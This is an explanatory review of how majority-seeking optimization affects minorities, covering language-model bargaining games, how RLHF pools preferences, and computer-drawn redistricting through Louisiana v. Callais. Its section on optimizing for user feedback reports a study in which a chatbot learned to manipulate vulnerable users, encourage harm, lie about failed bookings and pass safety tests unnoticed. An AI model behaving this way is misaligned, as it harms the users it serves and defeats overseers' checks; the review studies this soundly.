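Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, came closest to testing this. Each of three agents represented a group and was told to get the best result for it. One agent chose the final proposal, and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, each group received a fallback payment that everyone knew in advance. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, but each game had exactly one plan that was better than the fallback for all three groups.

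Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played each of these games twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. Under majority rule, two of the three groups could pass a plan. They did so in 15 of the 24 votes, and every time the plan left the third group with less than its fallback.

The games under unanimity suggest that the proposers chose what was good for their own group without working out whose votes they needed. A proposer who needs all three votes should choose the plan that benefits everyone, but the proposers did so in only two of 24 games, and no plan passed in the other 22. Under majority rule, the same mistake often does the proposer no harm, and the result looks just like a calculated choice of Riker's minimal winning coalition.

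Ali found the same weakness in a Qwen model playing under unanimity. In one game, the fallback was 41 points for the proposer's group and 42 for each of the others. The proposer could have chosen a plan worth 57, 47 and 50 points, which benefited all three. It instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the group offered 33 voted no. Over 60 games, proposers who saw only the payoffs and a reminder of the voting rule reached agreement six times. When Ali also showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, they reached agreement 31 times. Choosing plans at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone.

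In a follow-up to the GPT-4.1 games, Ali gave the proposers a count of the groups that would gain and advised them to assume that each group would vote for its own interest. With this help, the proposers were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that profited them most among those that could pass. Such a plan has to benefit everyone under unanimity, but it can leave one group worse off under majority rule. GPT-4.1 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer of the mistakes this help corrected. If so, better reasoning would produce more agreements under unanimity and more deliberate exclusion under majority rule.

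In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had language-model agents sort themselves into teams without a vote, so no team could impose costs on outsiders. Larger teams are harder to coordinate in their model, and in one example a pair of agents produces three times as much value as a team of three. An agent may therefore be left out because the team works better without it, so a small team is not in itself a sign of exploitation.

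*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, using language models tuned on the parties' manifestos. It included only the three parties that actually governed together, so the agents could not form a smaller coalition. In an early test, the researchers told the model that brokered the agreement how much bargaining power each party had. A model without party tuning still favoured the moderate parties, while one tuned to represent the largest party gave the stronger parties the advantage that their power implied. A language model's restraint towards weak partners may therefore disappear when a party tunes the model to represent its own side.

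## Does training on pooled human preferences also favour the majority?

Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better, usually one person at a time, and then train the model on everyone's choices together. Although developers seldom ask people to vote on a policy, the result still depends on whose preferences prevail when people disagree.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model already trained to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person called a labeller picks the better one. If the prompt asks for a drink suggestion, for example, one answer might propose coffee and the other tea. Labellers often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects that used trained labellers.

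The developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) of two answers into the probability that a person prefers *a*:

exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

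In the last step, training adjusts the language model to raise the expected score of its answers, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might find strange answers that score well only because the reward model is imperfect.

The reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input, but not the identity of the person who judged the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". Even if two groups of labellers want different things, the model must give each answer a single score.

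### An election among answers

Each comparison works like a vote for one answer against another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count. In a Borda count among three answers, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. In their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) note that developers get this voting rule even when they intended to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

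When the formula fits the data best, an answer's predicted win rates against all its rivals add up to the same total as its actual win rates. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so its total is higher too. Ranking answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, which is what Borda points measure.

With only two answers, this is simple majority rule. With three, the majority's first choice can lose. Suppose three of five people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although a majority prefers A to both others. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

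The Borda count helps the minority here because two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But this protection depends on including C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. Developers can therefore influence which answer wins by choosing which answers to compare, much as an agenda setter does by choosing which proposals come to a vote.

Whether RLHF follows the majority also depends on how the labels are collected. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports an earlier result that RLHF follows the majority if a single person labels each comparison. The paper also shows why no scores can fit a majority cycle. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, each answer would have to score 0.69 points more than the next one in the cycle, which is impossible.

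### What a comparison leaves out

Like a vote, a preference comparison does not record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students badly.

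Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes. Mentioning the grant lowers the chatbot's value to each of them from 50 to 49 and raises its value to each low-income student from 20 to 30. The average value rises from 44 to 45.2, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

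They do not conclude that strong preferences should always prevail, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their remedy is to give each answer a range of possible scores rather than one. A wide range shows that labellers disagree, and developers can then choose answers by the low end of the range. In a test on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, using the low end cut the share of cases in which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one from 25% to 13%. The test involved two sets of labelling instructions rather than two groups of people. With groups of people, choosing by the low end could give a very small group something close to a veto.

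Another remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, tries to raise the satisfaction of the worst-off group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-step method that learns a separate reward model for each type of labeller from the comparisons, then trains the language model to maximize the lowest group's score. In the college example, it would mention the grant, because that raises the low-income students from 20 to 30. But it would also accept a change that raised them only from 20 to 21 and lowered everyone else from 50 to 31, cutting the average from 44 to 29. It also cannot protect a minority it fails to detect, and it has to measure different groups' satisfaction on a common scale, which simple preference comparisons do not provide.

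People who care more may also choose more consistently, so repeated comparisons can reveal something about how strongly they feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula. They measure how much average satisfaction a training method can lose by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average the method delivers. The best possible distortion is 1. At 10, people may get only a tenth of the satisfaction they could have had.

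The answer depends on how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. Call this sharpness *s*:

| Training method | Distortion when *s* is large |
|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | About *s*/2, the lowest any method can guarantee |
| RLHF, with no limit on drift from the starting model | At least about *s* |
| RLHF, with such a limit | Grows exponentially with *s*, or has no upper bound, depending on how developers choose the pairs |

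The same lower bounds hold for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The loss arises because many people with weak preferences can outweigh a few with very strong ones. If *s* is 20, people pick an answer 73% of the time when it is worth 0.05 more to them than the other, and practically every time when it is worth 1 more. The second preference is 20 times as strong, but it moves the vote only about twice as far from an even split.

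These bounds describe the worst case, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is under the more favourable ways of choosing pairs. Distortion also measures the average, so a method with low distortion could still neglect a small group.

### How a tiny lead becomes a complete win

Suppose a question has five possible answers, and five groups of people each have a different favourite. Group 1 makes up 21% of the population, group 2 makes up 19%, and the other three make up 20% each. Everyone is indifferent among the answers that are not their favourite, so they split evenly when comparing two of those.

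Answer 1 then wins 51% of its comparisons with answer 2 and 50.5% with each of the others. Its Borda count is slightly higher than the others', and a reward model gives it a slightly higher score. If the last step of training only maximizes that score, the language model gives answer 1 every time, since any other answer would lower the expected score. The other 79% of people never get their favourite answer. If two of the groups had been slightly different in size, the model could have always given another group's favourite instead.

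Kim and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that RLHF without the drift penalty cannot guarantee groups even a small fraction of their proportional share. They prove the same for Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no scores. Its solution is a way of answering that no rival could beat in more than half of the comparisons, on average. In a majority cycle like Dong and colleagues' example, the solution gives each of the three answers a third of the time. But if one answer beats every other, however narrowly, the solution always gives that answer. Nash learning, the method with the lowest distortion, therefore excludes the other four groups as completely as RLHF does.

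The winners in this example are only a fifth of the population, fewer than in any minimal winning coalition. They win without a majority because the rest of the population is divided.

The losers are also harmed much less than in the budget examples, because the system ignores their preferences but doesn't take anything from them to give to group 1. A disliked answer does less harm than a policy that takes away someone's income or home, since the user can rephrase the question, ask another chatbot or disregard the answer. The harm is greater when the answer leaves out something the user needed but didn't know to ask for, as with the Pell Grant, or when an official uses the model to decide what happens to other people.

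### Preference collapse

In practice the drift penalty keeps the model from going all the way to one answer, but it doesn't make the answers proportional. Under the penalty, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability in the starting model, multiplied by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its score. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, and the reward model captures this exactly, the language model gives that answer with these probabilities:

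| Penalty weight β | The starting model gives both answers equally often | The starting model gives the more popular answer 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 98% | More than 99% |

Training exaggerates a small lead when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. A strong penalty preserves whatever lean that model had before it learned from people's comparisons. In 2024 Xiao and colleagues called the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically disappear, "preference collapse". They showed that it can happen even with a perfect reward model, so better preference data would not be enough to prevent it.

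Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, which is larger for rare answers. With exactly this bonus, the best strategy is to give each answer as often as the reward model's formula predicts people would choose it. They tested a version of the method on two language models and measured how far each model's answers were from the preferences predicted by the reward model. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the gap shrank by about 29% on the larger model, Llama-2-7B, and by 41% on OPT-1.3B. A gap remained on both models, and because the method copies the reward model's predictions, it can only be as fair as those predictions.

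### Giving each group a share

Kim and colleagues instead try to estimate each group's size from the comparisons alone. People whose favourite is answer 1 will choose it over any rival, so their share of the population can't be larger than the share who choose answer 1 over its strongest rival, which is 50.5% in the example with five groups. The method calculates this limit for every answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its limit. Answer 1 then appears 20.4% of the time, answer 2 19.8%, and the others just under 20% each.

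This comes close to the true shares because the example is symmetrical. Different populations can produce identical comparisons, so no method can always recover the shares from them. Kim and colleagues prove that, with 20 possible answers, no method that learns only from comparisons can guarantee every group more than a tenth of its proportional share. With two answers, their method matches the shares exactly.

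They also prove that no method can both answer proportionally and always give the answer that beats every other. In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's recommendation was preferred to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but it never recommended most groups' favourites. The proportional method's recommendations were preferred 60% of the time, but it recommended every group's favourite at least 49% as often as the group's share of the population would warrant.

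Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on computer-generated preferences. They drew the favourite colours of 1,000 simulated evaluators at random, and GPT-4.1 made the comparisons for groups that differed in expertise or in preferred style. They compared their method with DPO. Popularity in the table below is how often the simulated evaluators would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. The group share is that of the worst-served group, where 1 would be fully proportional:

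| Subject of the disagreement | Popularity, proportional method | Popularity, DPO | Lowest group share, proportional method | Lowest group share, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The trade-off is clear for colours, where Kim and colleagues could calculate the probabilities directly. For the other two, GPT-4.1 had to judge which group each answer would suit, which adds noise. The proportional method gained little on expertise, and even on colours the worst-served group got less than a tenth of its share.

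Proportional answers suit matters of taste better than matters of fact. If a fifth of labellers believe a false medical claim, nobody is better off when the model repeats it a fifth of the time. The method also considers only favourites, so it can't give a group the second-best answer that everyone could live with. (The proportional veto core, which lets groups block answers they strongly dislike, belongs to "Would a different decision rule protect the minority?")

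A user in one of the five groups would still get somebody else's favourite about four times out of five. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, avoid this by letting the model write several answers and the user pick one. They prove that a model giving *k* answers can always be trained so that, against any single rival answer, a random user has a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of liking the best of the *k* at least as much. That chance is 50% for one answer, 80% for four and 90% for nine, and no method can do better in general. To reach 80% with four answers, a model must at least sometimes give any answer that is the favourite of more than a fifth of the population.

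Offering several answers only works if they differ. A model trained by Nash learning may write the same majority answer four times, and its guarantee then stays at about 50%. Cai and Zheng therefore change the training. To produce four answers, they have five copies of the model compete, and each is trained to write an answer that a user would prefer to all four of the others. A copy that repeats the popular answer gains little, so the training preserves variety.

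### Averaging and exaggeration

Developers can also pool people's values directly. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people chose who should survive in imagined accidents involving self-driving cars. Some of the project's researchers and other collaborators later proposed describing each person's values as a list of weights, such as those given to the number or age of the people saved, and averaging the lists. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the effects of this averaging in a population made up of two groups, each of whose members all share the same values.

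Suppose each group's preferences are represented by an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If the arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree in half of all cases. With a minority of 30%, averaging the arrows in proportion to group size produces an arrow about 23 degrees from the majority's. It matches the minority's preference in 23/90 of the disputed cases, or 26%. If the groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, that share falls to about 13%. Honest averaging therefore gives the minority less than its proportional share, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most.

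The minority does worse still if people misreport their values. Because it is larger, the majority can always tilt its reported arrow just far enough away from the minority's to cancel the minority's influence. Its members can do this without coordinating, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome where both groups settle on a fixed report. When the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no such outcome exists, because each side keeps wanting to change its report.

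Misreporting can also help a minority. Kim and colleagues give an example using the Borda count in which 55% of people prefer answer 1 and 45% prefer answer 2. Answer 1 would win if everyone reported truthfully, but answer 2 wins if the 45% pretend that answer 1 is their last choice instead of their second. Labellers would need to know a good deal about one another to do this on purpose. An organized group would have a better chance than a scattered one, whatever its size.

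Feffer and colleagues considered two replacements for the average. Taking the median of each weight stops individuals from gaining by misreporting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their values gives people no reason to lie and gives the minority, on average, a share of decisions proportional to its size. But it leaves a great deal to chance, which is hard to accept if the decision is made once and governs every car on the road.

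### A small group that approves of harm

A developer's labellers usually judge answers to other people's questions. Developers can also train on free feedback from the users themselves, such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a few of those users reward harmful answers.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users. In one setting, the users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist, about drinking, gambling, violence and similar problems. Each user had a written background, and another model rated the chatbot's reply from that user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth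 as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with the new version.

Most users rated the chatbot highly for good advice, but the "gameable" ones, whose backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent on it, rated it highly for encouraging what they already wanted to do. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. In one experimental conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets, and the chatbot praised the plan.

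The chatbot could use almost any clue to tell the groups apart. In further tests, half of the users were gameable. When the only visible difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart by their favourite colour. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it had to work out during the conversation which kind it was talking to, and it made more mistakes. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

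The 2% were not outvoted. The training rewarded every user's approval, as a vote-count objective does, and harmful advice was the easiest way to win theirs. Each of El and Zou's speeches had to win over a whole audience, whereas this chatbot could adapt its message to each user. Rewarding every vote therefore gives a system a reason to seek a minority's approval, but not necessarily to act in that minority's interest.

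Ordinary safety checks could easily miss this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, making up as much as 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm and raised the chatbot's scores on the tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better. But in a setting where the chatbot had to report failed bookings, this filter stopped it from lying about them and led it to talk users out of booking instead.

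The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but doesn't measure how many real people it would harm. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour after training larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Using paid labellers offers some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and so cannot target particular labellers.

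### Personal models and shared decisions

Personalized models, which learn each user's preferences separately, are attractive because of this same ability to adapt. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that they can serve people with unusual preferences without making the majority worse off. If 60% of labellers like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, for example, a personalized model can give each group the style it prefers. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on one set of tests. She also lists dangers, including manipulation and filter bubbles, in which people hear only what they already believe, and proposes safety rules that no user's preferences can override. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, such rules would have had to work on conversations that the filter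 did not flag as harmful.

Personal models and a choice of answers both let different people have different things, which is impossible when a hospital has one kidney to allocate or a town has one budget. For such decisions, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train a model for the greatest total benefit while capping the harm to any person or group, provided that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Developers must estimate those preferences separately for each person or group, so they cannot start from anonymous comparisons pooled across everyone.

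## What does computer-drawn redistricting show about optimizing for a majority?

The evidence on AI systems so far comes from games, simulations and small training runs. Electoral maps provide a much longer record of people using software to win a majority of seats. In most American states, the legislature draws the districts for the US House of Representatives and for its own elections, so the party in control can choose lines that help it. Each district usually elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

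Computer-drawn redistricting is the best-documented case of optimizing for a majority because the maps are public and officials publish vote counts for each precinct, a small local voting area. Researchers can also generate thousands of other maps for the same voters and compare them with the one the mapmaker chose, which is rarely possible for a budget or a tax law.

### Packing and cracking

A mapmaker can waste a group's votes by packing or cracking. Packing puts the group's members into a few districts, which they win by many more votes than they need. Cracking spreads them over many districts so that they lose in each one.

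Suppose 25 voters live in five districts of five voters each. Nine support party A and 16 support party B. Depending on the map, A can win anything from no seats to three. The last column shows how often A would win that number of seats if chance alone assigned voters to districts:

| Example: A's supporters in each district | Seats for A | How often chance gives A this many seats |
|---|---|---|
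| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 12% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 61% |
| 5, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 26% |
| 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.5% |

In the last map, A wins a majority of the seats with 36% of the voters. The map splits six of B's supporters among the three districts that A wins, two in each, and packs the other ten into the two remaining districts.

In a state with many large districts, A could win with just over a quarter of the voters, as in Mill's parliament. Real mapmakers have less freedom, because they cannot choose where people live and their districts usually have to be connected and nearly equal in population.

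A party can waste a racial minority's votes without disliking that minority, because it only needs to know where its opponents live. If the minority lives close together and votes heavily for one party, software that maximized the other party's seats would tend to concentrate the minority's neighbourhoods in a few districts or split them among several, even if it had no data on race.

### Sorting voters instead of pleasing them

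Unlike the AI systems in earlier sections, a mapmaker does not need anyone's approval. Koster and colleagues' system had to offer people something they would vote for, while a mapmaker wins by regrouping people whose opinions stay the same. The losers may be a majority of the voters, as B's supporters are in the example. They also have less chance to recover by bargaining, because a cracked community cannot offer the mapmaker a better deal and a map often lasts for several elections.

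Outvoted minorities lose representation. They may lose money or services later as a result, but a map does not directly transfer anything from one person to another. The party also chooses the objective and decides whether to adopt the map. Redistricting is therefore evidence about what happens when people use a powerful search to win a majority, not about what an AI system would choose to pursue.

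### How software searches for maps

A program can start with a legal map, move a few precincts into a neighbouring district, and keep the change if a party's predicted number of seats does not fall. Repeating this many times can produce a map that strongly favours that party, even though the program examines only a tiny fraction of the possible maps. Duchin and Spencer (2021), in *Models, Race, and the Law*, estimate that a full-sized problem probably has in the range of a googol competing maps, or 1 followed by 100 zeros.

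Researchers use similar software to see what maps look like when nobody is seeking an advantage. They generate an ensemble, a large collection of maps drawn at random under stated rules. A common method is ReCom, short for "recombination", which DeFord, Duchin and Solomon introduced in *Recombination* (2019). *3:1 Nesting Rules in Redistricting* (2023) describes its basic step. The program merges two neighbouring districts and draws a random spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the precincts in the merged area without forming a loop. Cutting any link splits the tree into two connected parts. The program cuts a link that gives the two parts nearly equal populations, and they become the new districts. It then repeats the process with another pair of districts.

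ReCom tends to produce compact districts, and *Compact Redistricting Plans Have Many Spanning Trees* (2021) examines the mathematical reason. The paper also reports that map commissions in Michigan and Wisconsin planned to use ReCom to evaluate proposals.

An ensemble can show that a map is an outlier. Duchin and Spencer compare this to testing a coin. If 1,000 tosses give 586 heads, the coin is probably unfair. But 504 and 508 heads are both normal, and a coin that gives 504 is no fairer than one that gives 508. If a party wins far more seats under the real map than under almost any map in the ensemble, the mapmaker was probably pursuing something that the ensemble's rules left out. In the 25-voter example, a map that gave A three seats would raise this suspicion, since chance produces one only about once in 200 tries.

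According to *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021), ensembles played key roles in court cases over maps in North Carolina and Pennsylvania. But in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour a party. Since then, an ensemble that exposes a partisan map has been of use mainly in state courts and to commissions. (Whether ensembles could also check an AI system's proposals is a question for "Can protection be written into the objective and checked?")

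### Maps drawn without regard to race

Ensembles can also show how minorities would fare if mapmakers ignored race. In *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights*, Chen and Stephanopoulos (2021) generated 1,000 race-blind maps of state legislative districts for each of 19 states. The maps did at least as well as the real ones on traditional criteria such as compactness, equal population and keeping counties whole.

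They then counted the "opportunity districts", where minority voters can elect the candidate they prefer. A district qualifies if that candidate wins and gets more votes from minority voters than from white voters. In a district of 100 voters, a candidate who wins with 35 minority votes and 20 white votes meets this test, even if minority voters are not a majority there. Black and Hispanic voters count together only if both groups prefer the same candidate.

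| State and group | Opportunity districts in the real map | Median of the race-blind maps | Range of the race-blind maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, Black voters | 27 | 23 | 18–27 |
| Illinois, Black voters | 21 | 19 | 15–24 |
| Florida, Hispanic voters | 7 | 10 | 8–13 |

Most states resembled Alabama or Illinois. Chen and Stephanopoulos trace the extra districts to the early 1990s, when many states believed that the law required them to create as many as possible. But many of these districts had more minority voters than were needed to elect the candidates those voters preferred. The race-blind maps concentrated minority voters less and relied more on coalitions with white voters.

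To measure the effect on the parties, Chen and Stephanopoulos generated another 1,000 maps per state that kept the existing number of opportunity districts. Compared with these, the race-blind maps gave Republicans more seats in the Deep South and made little difference elsewhere.

Duchin and Spencer replied that these counts were too unstable to rely on. Because ballots are secret, researchers have to use precinct results and population data to estimate how each racial group voted. Chen and Stephanopoulos counted 46 opportunity districts in the Texas state house, but Duchin and Spencer got counts from 34 to 51 by changing four settings in the estimation. They also objected to treating the median as a benchmark, which makes a state with one district fewer than the median appear to underrepresent minorities. Chen and Stephanopoulos answered that their estimation methods were standard in voting-rights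 cases and that they had reported the full ranges as well as the medians.

For their main objection, which does not depend on these estimates, Duchin and Spencer generated two million race-blind maps for each state and type of legislature, 114 million in all. They then counted the districts where most voting-age residents were Black. No map's share of these districts matched the Black share of the state's population. Louisiana is about one-third Black and has six seats in Congress, but only six of its two million congressional maps had even one majority-Black district.

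A district can give Black voters a realistic opportunity to elect their preferred candidates without having a Black majority. When Duchin and Spencer lowered the threshold to 40% Black, many more districts qualified, and some maps exceeded the proportional share. But in Alabama, Louisiana and South Carolina, the median congressional map still had no districts that met the lower threshold.

Minorities do badly in random maps because a minority spread evenly across districts loses in every one. In the 25-voter example, A's supporters make up 36% of the voters but win an average of 23% of the seats when voters are assigned to districts at random. District size also matters. A congressional district in Louisiana has more than 17 times as many people as a state-house district, so a neighbourhood that fills a state-house district may be a small part of a congressional one.

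The two studies disagree about how to measure the loss, but both indicate that race-blind mapping would usually leave minorities with fewer districts. This can happen even when a mapmaker seeks no partisan advantage, because single-winner districts already put smaller groups at a disadvantage. Keeping racial data from the software is therefore not enough to protect minorities. A race-blind map also reproduces the effects of past discrimination on where people live.

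### The Voting Rights Act as a constraint

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states from denying people the vote because of race. Section 2, as amended in 1982, bans voting rules that leave a racial group with less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives it prefers. It also states that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population.

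In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court set conditions for challenging a map under Section 2. The minority had to be large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district. Its members had to vote mostly alike, and the white majority had to vote together often enough to defeat the minority's preferred candidates. A court then considered the wider circumstances, including the state's history of discrimination.

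Section 2 constrained a party that wanted as many seats as possible. When these conditions held, the party could not legally crack such a community, even if doing so would have won another seat.

Louisiana's legislature satisfied the constraint while protecting Republican incumbents. Its 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six, and a federal judge ruled that it probably violated Section 2. The challengers had proposed a map with a second one, but it would have put Julia Letlow, a Republican member of Congress, in a mostly Democratic district. The legislature instead drew a second majority-Black district that stretched about 250 miles from Baton Rouge to Shreveport, which protected Letlow and two Republican leaders in the House, Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise. Another group then sued, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally sorted voters by race.

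### Louisiana v. Callais

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) struck down the new map on 29 April by six votes to three. The Court held that Section 2 had not required a second majority-Black district, so Louisiana had no compelling reason to use race in drawing one. It also changed what challengers must show to win a Section 2 case:

| Evidence | Before *Callais* | After *Callais* |
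|---|---|---|
| Alternative maps | Show that another reasonable majority-minority district is possible | Do so without using race as a criterion, and meet all of the state's legitimate goals as well as its own map does |
| Voting patterns | Show that racial groups support different candidates | Show that party loyalty does not explain the difference |
| Wider circumstances | Include past discrimination and its continuing effects | Focus on intentional discrimination today |

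The state's legitimate goals include partisan ones. If the state wants a particular partisan distribution of voters, or a specific margin of victory for an incumbent, the challengers' map must achieve that too. Before the ruling, a party could lose a seat because of Section 2. Now Section 2 helps a minority mainly when protecting its district doesn't hurt the party.

Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the majority opinion, described redistricting much like an optimization problem. He imagined an algorithm whose settings include the number of districts, equal population, and any other lawful aims the legislature chooses, such as helping one party. In his view, Section 2 entitles minority voters, like any other voters, to whatever chance of winning these settings produce. A Republican in a mostly Democratic district also has little chance of electing a Republican.

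The majority argued that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination. It concluded that Section 2 must focus on cases where the evidence strongly suggests such intent, although challengers do not have to prove it outright. Alito gave the example of a state that could draw many maps with majority-minority districts under its own criteria, but rejects them all without a legitimate reason.

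The majority also argued that conditions had changed since 1986, that Black voters now register and vote at rates similar to those of other voters, and that race often correlates with party. Alito wrote that without the new test, people could get around *Rucho* by presenting a complaint about a partisan map as one about race. He added that modern software lets challengers easily find an alternative map that meets the state's goals, if one exists.

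Justice Elena Kagan, in a dissent joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, described a state with a circular district in the middle whose population is 90% Black, surrounded by five districts that are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature slices the circle into six wedges and adds each to a mostly white district. If everyone in the state is either Black or white and the districts are equal in size, Black residents go from 90% of one district to about 23% of all six, and can no longer elect the candidates they prefer.

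Kagan wrote that this was the classic Section 2 violation under the old test. Under the new one, the state can say it wants six safe Republican seats, and no map with a majority-Black district can provide them. Even when both racial groups support the same party, a state can cite other goals, such as protecting an incumbent or keeping an old district together.

Kagan's main legal objection was that Congress had already rejected a test based on intent. In 1980, the Court had read Section 2 as banning only intentional discrimination, and two years later Congress amended it to cover results. The Court had upheld that approach as recently as 2023, in *Allen v. Milligan*. She also argued that social change did not call for a new test, because the old one applied only where people still lived apart and voted differently by race. She predicted that the ruling could eliminate most majority-minority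 districts created under the Act.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), a legal summary for members of Congress, says that the ruling significantly narrowed the circumstances in which such challenges are possible. Duchin and Spencer's maps also weaken the majority's argument about software. Challengers can probably find a suitable map if there is one, but very few race-blind maps of Louisiana have even one majority-Black congressional district, and the state's partisan goals reduce the choice further. A better search does not help when the conditions exclude almost every map. (Other ways in which courts protect minorities are the subject of "How well do constitutions protect people who are outvoted?")

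### The first elections after the ruling

Within about a month, Louisiana had approved a map designed to give Republicans another seat, PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026) reported on 29 May. The map left the state with one majority-Black district out of six. *Louisiana Lost a Majority-Black District, but Black Voters Are Still Showing Up* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that, before the November elections, Black voters cast more than a third of the state's early ballots. High turnout alone cannot restore the lost seat, because voters in a community split across districts are still outnumbered in each one.

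Alabama's legislature redrew the district of Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, to make it more favourable to Republicans. Figures still won with nearly 54% of the vote, according to News From The States' *Trump's gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026). The same article cites a memo from a Democratic redistricting committee claiming that Republicans made no net gains in the states where they had targeted Democratic seats. The committee has an interest in that conclusion, but ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026) also reported, from early results, that Democrats had kept seats Republicans had redrawn.

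These results do not show that minority districts are safe without Section 2. Wang (2026) reports in *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* that the ruling had opened the way for a record drop in Black representation in Congress, and that a national swing to the Democrats helped hold it off for now. A later swing towards the Republicans could cause that drop even if the maps stay the same.

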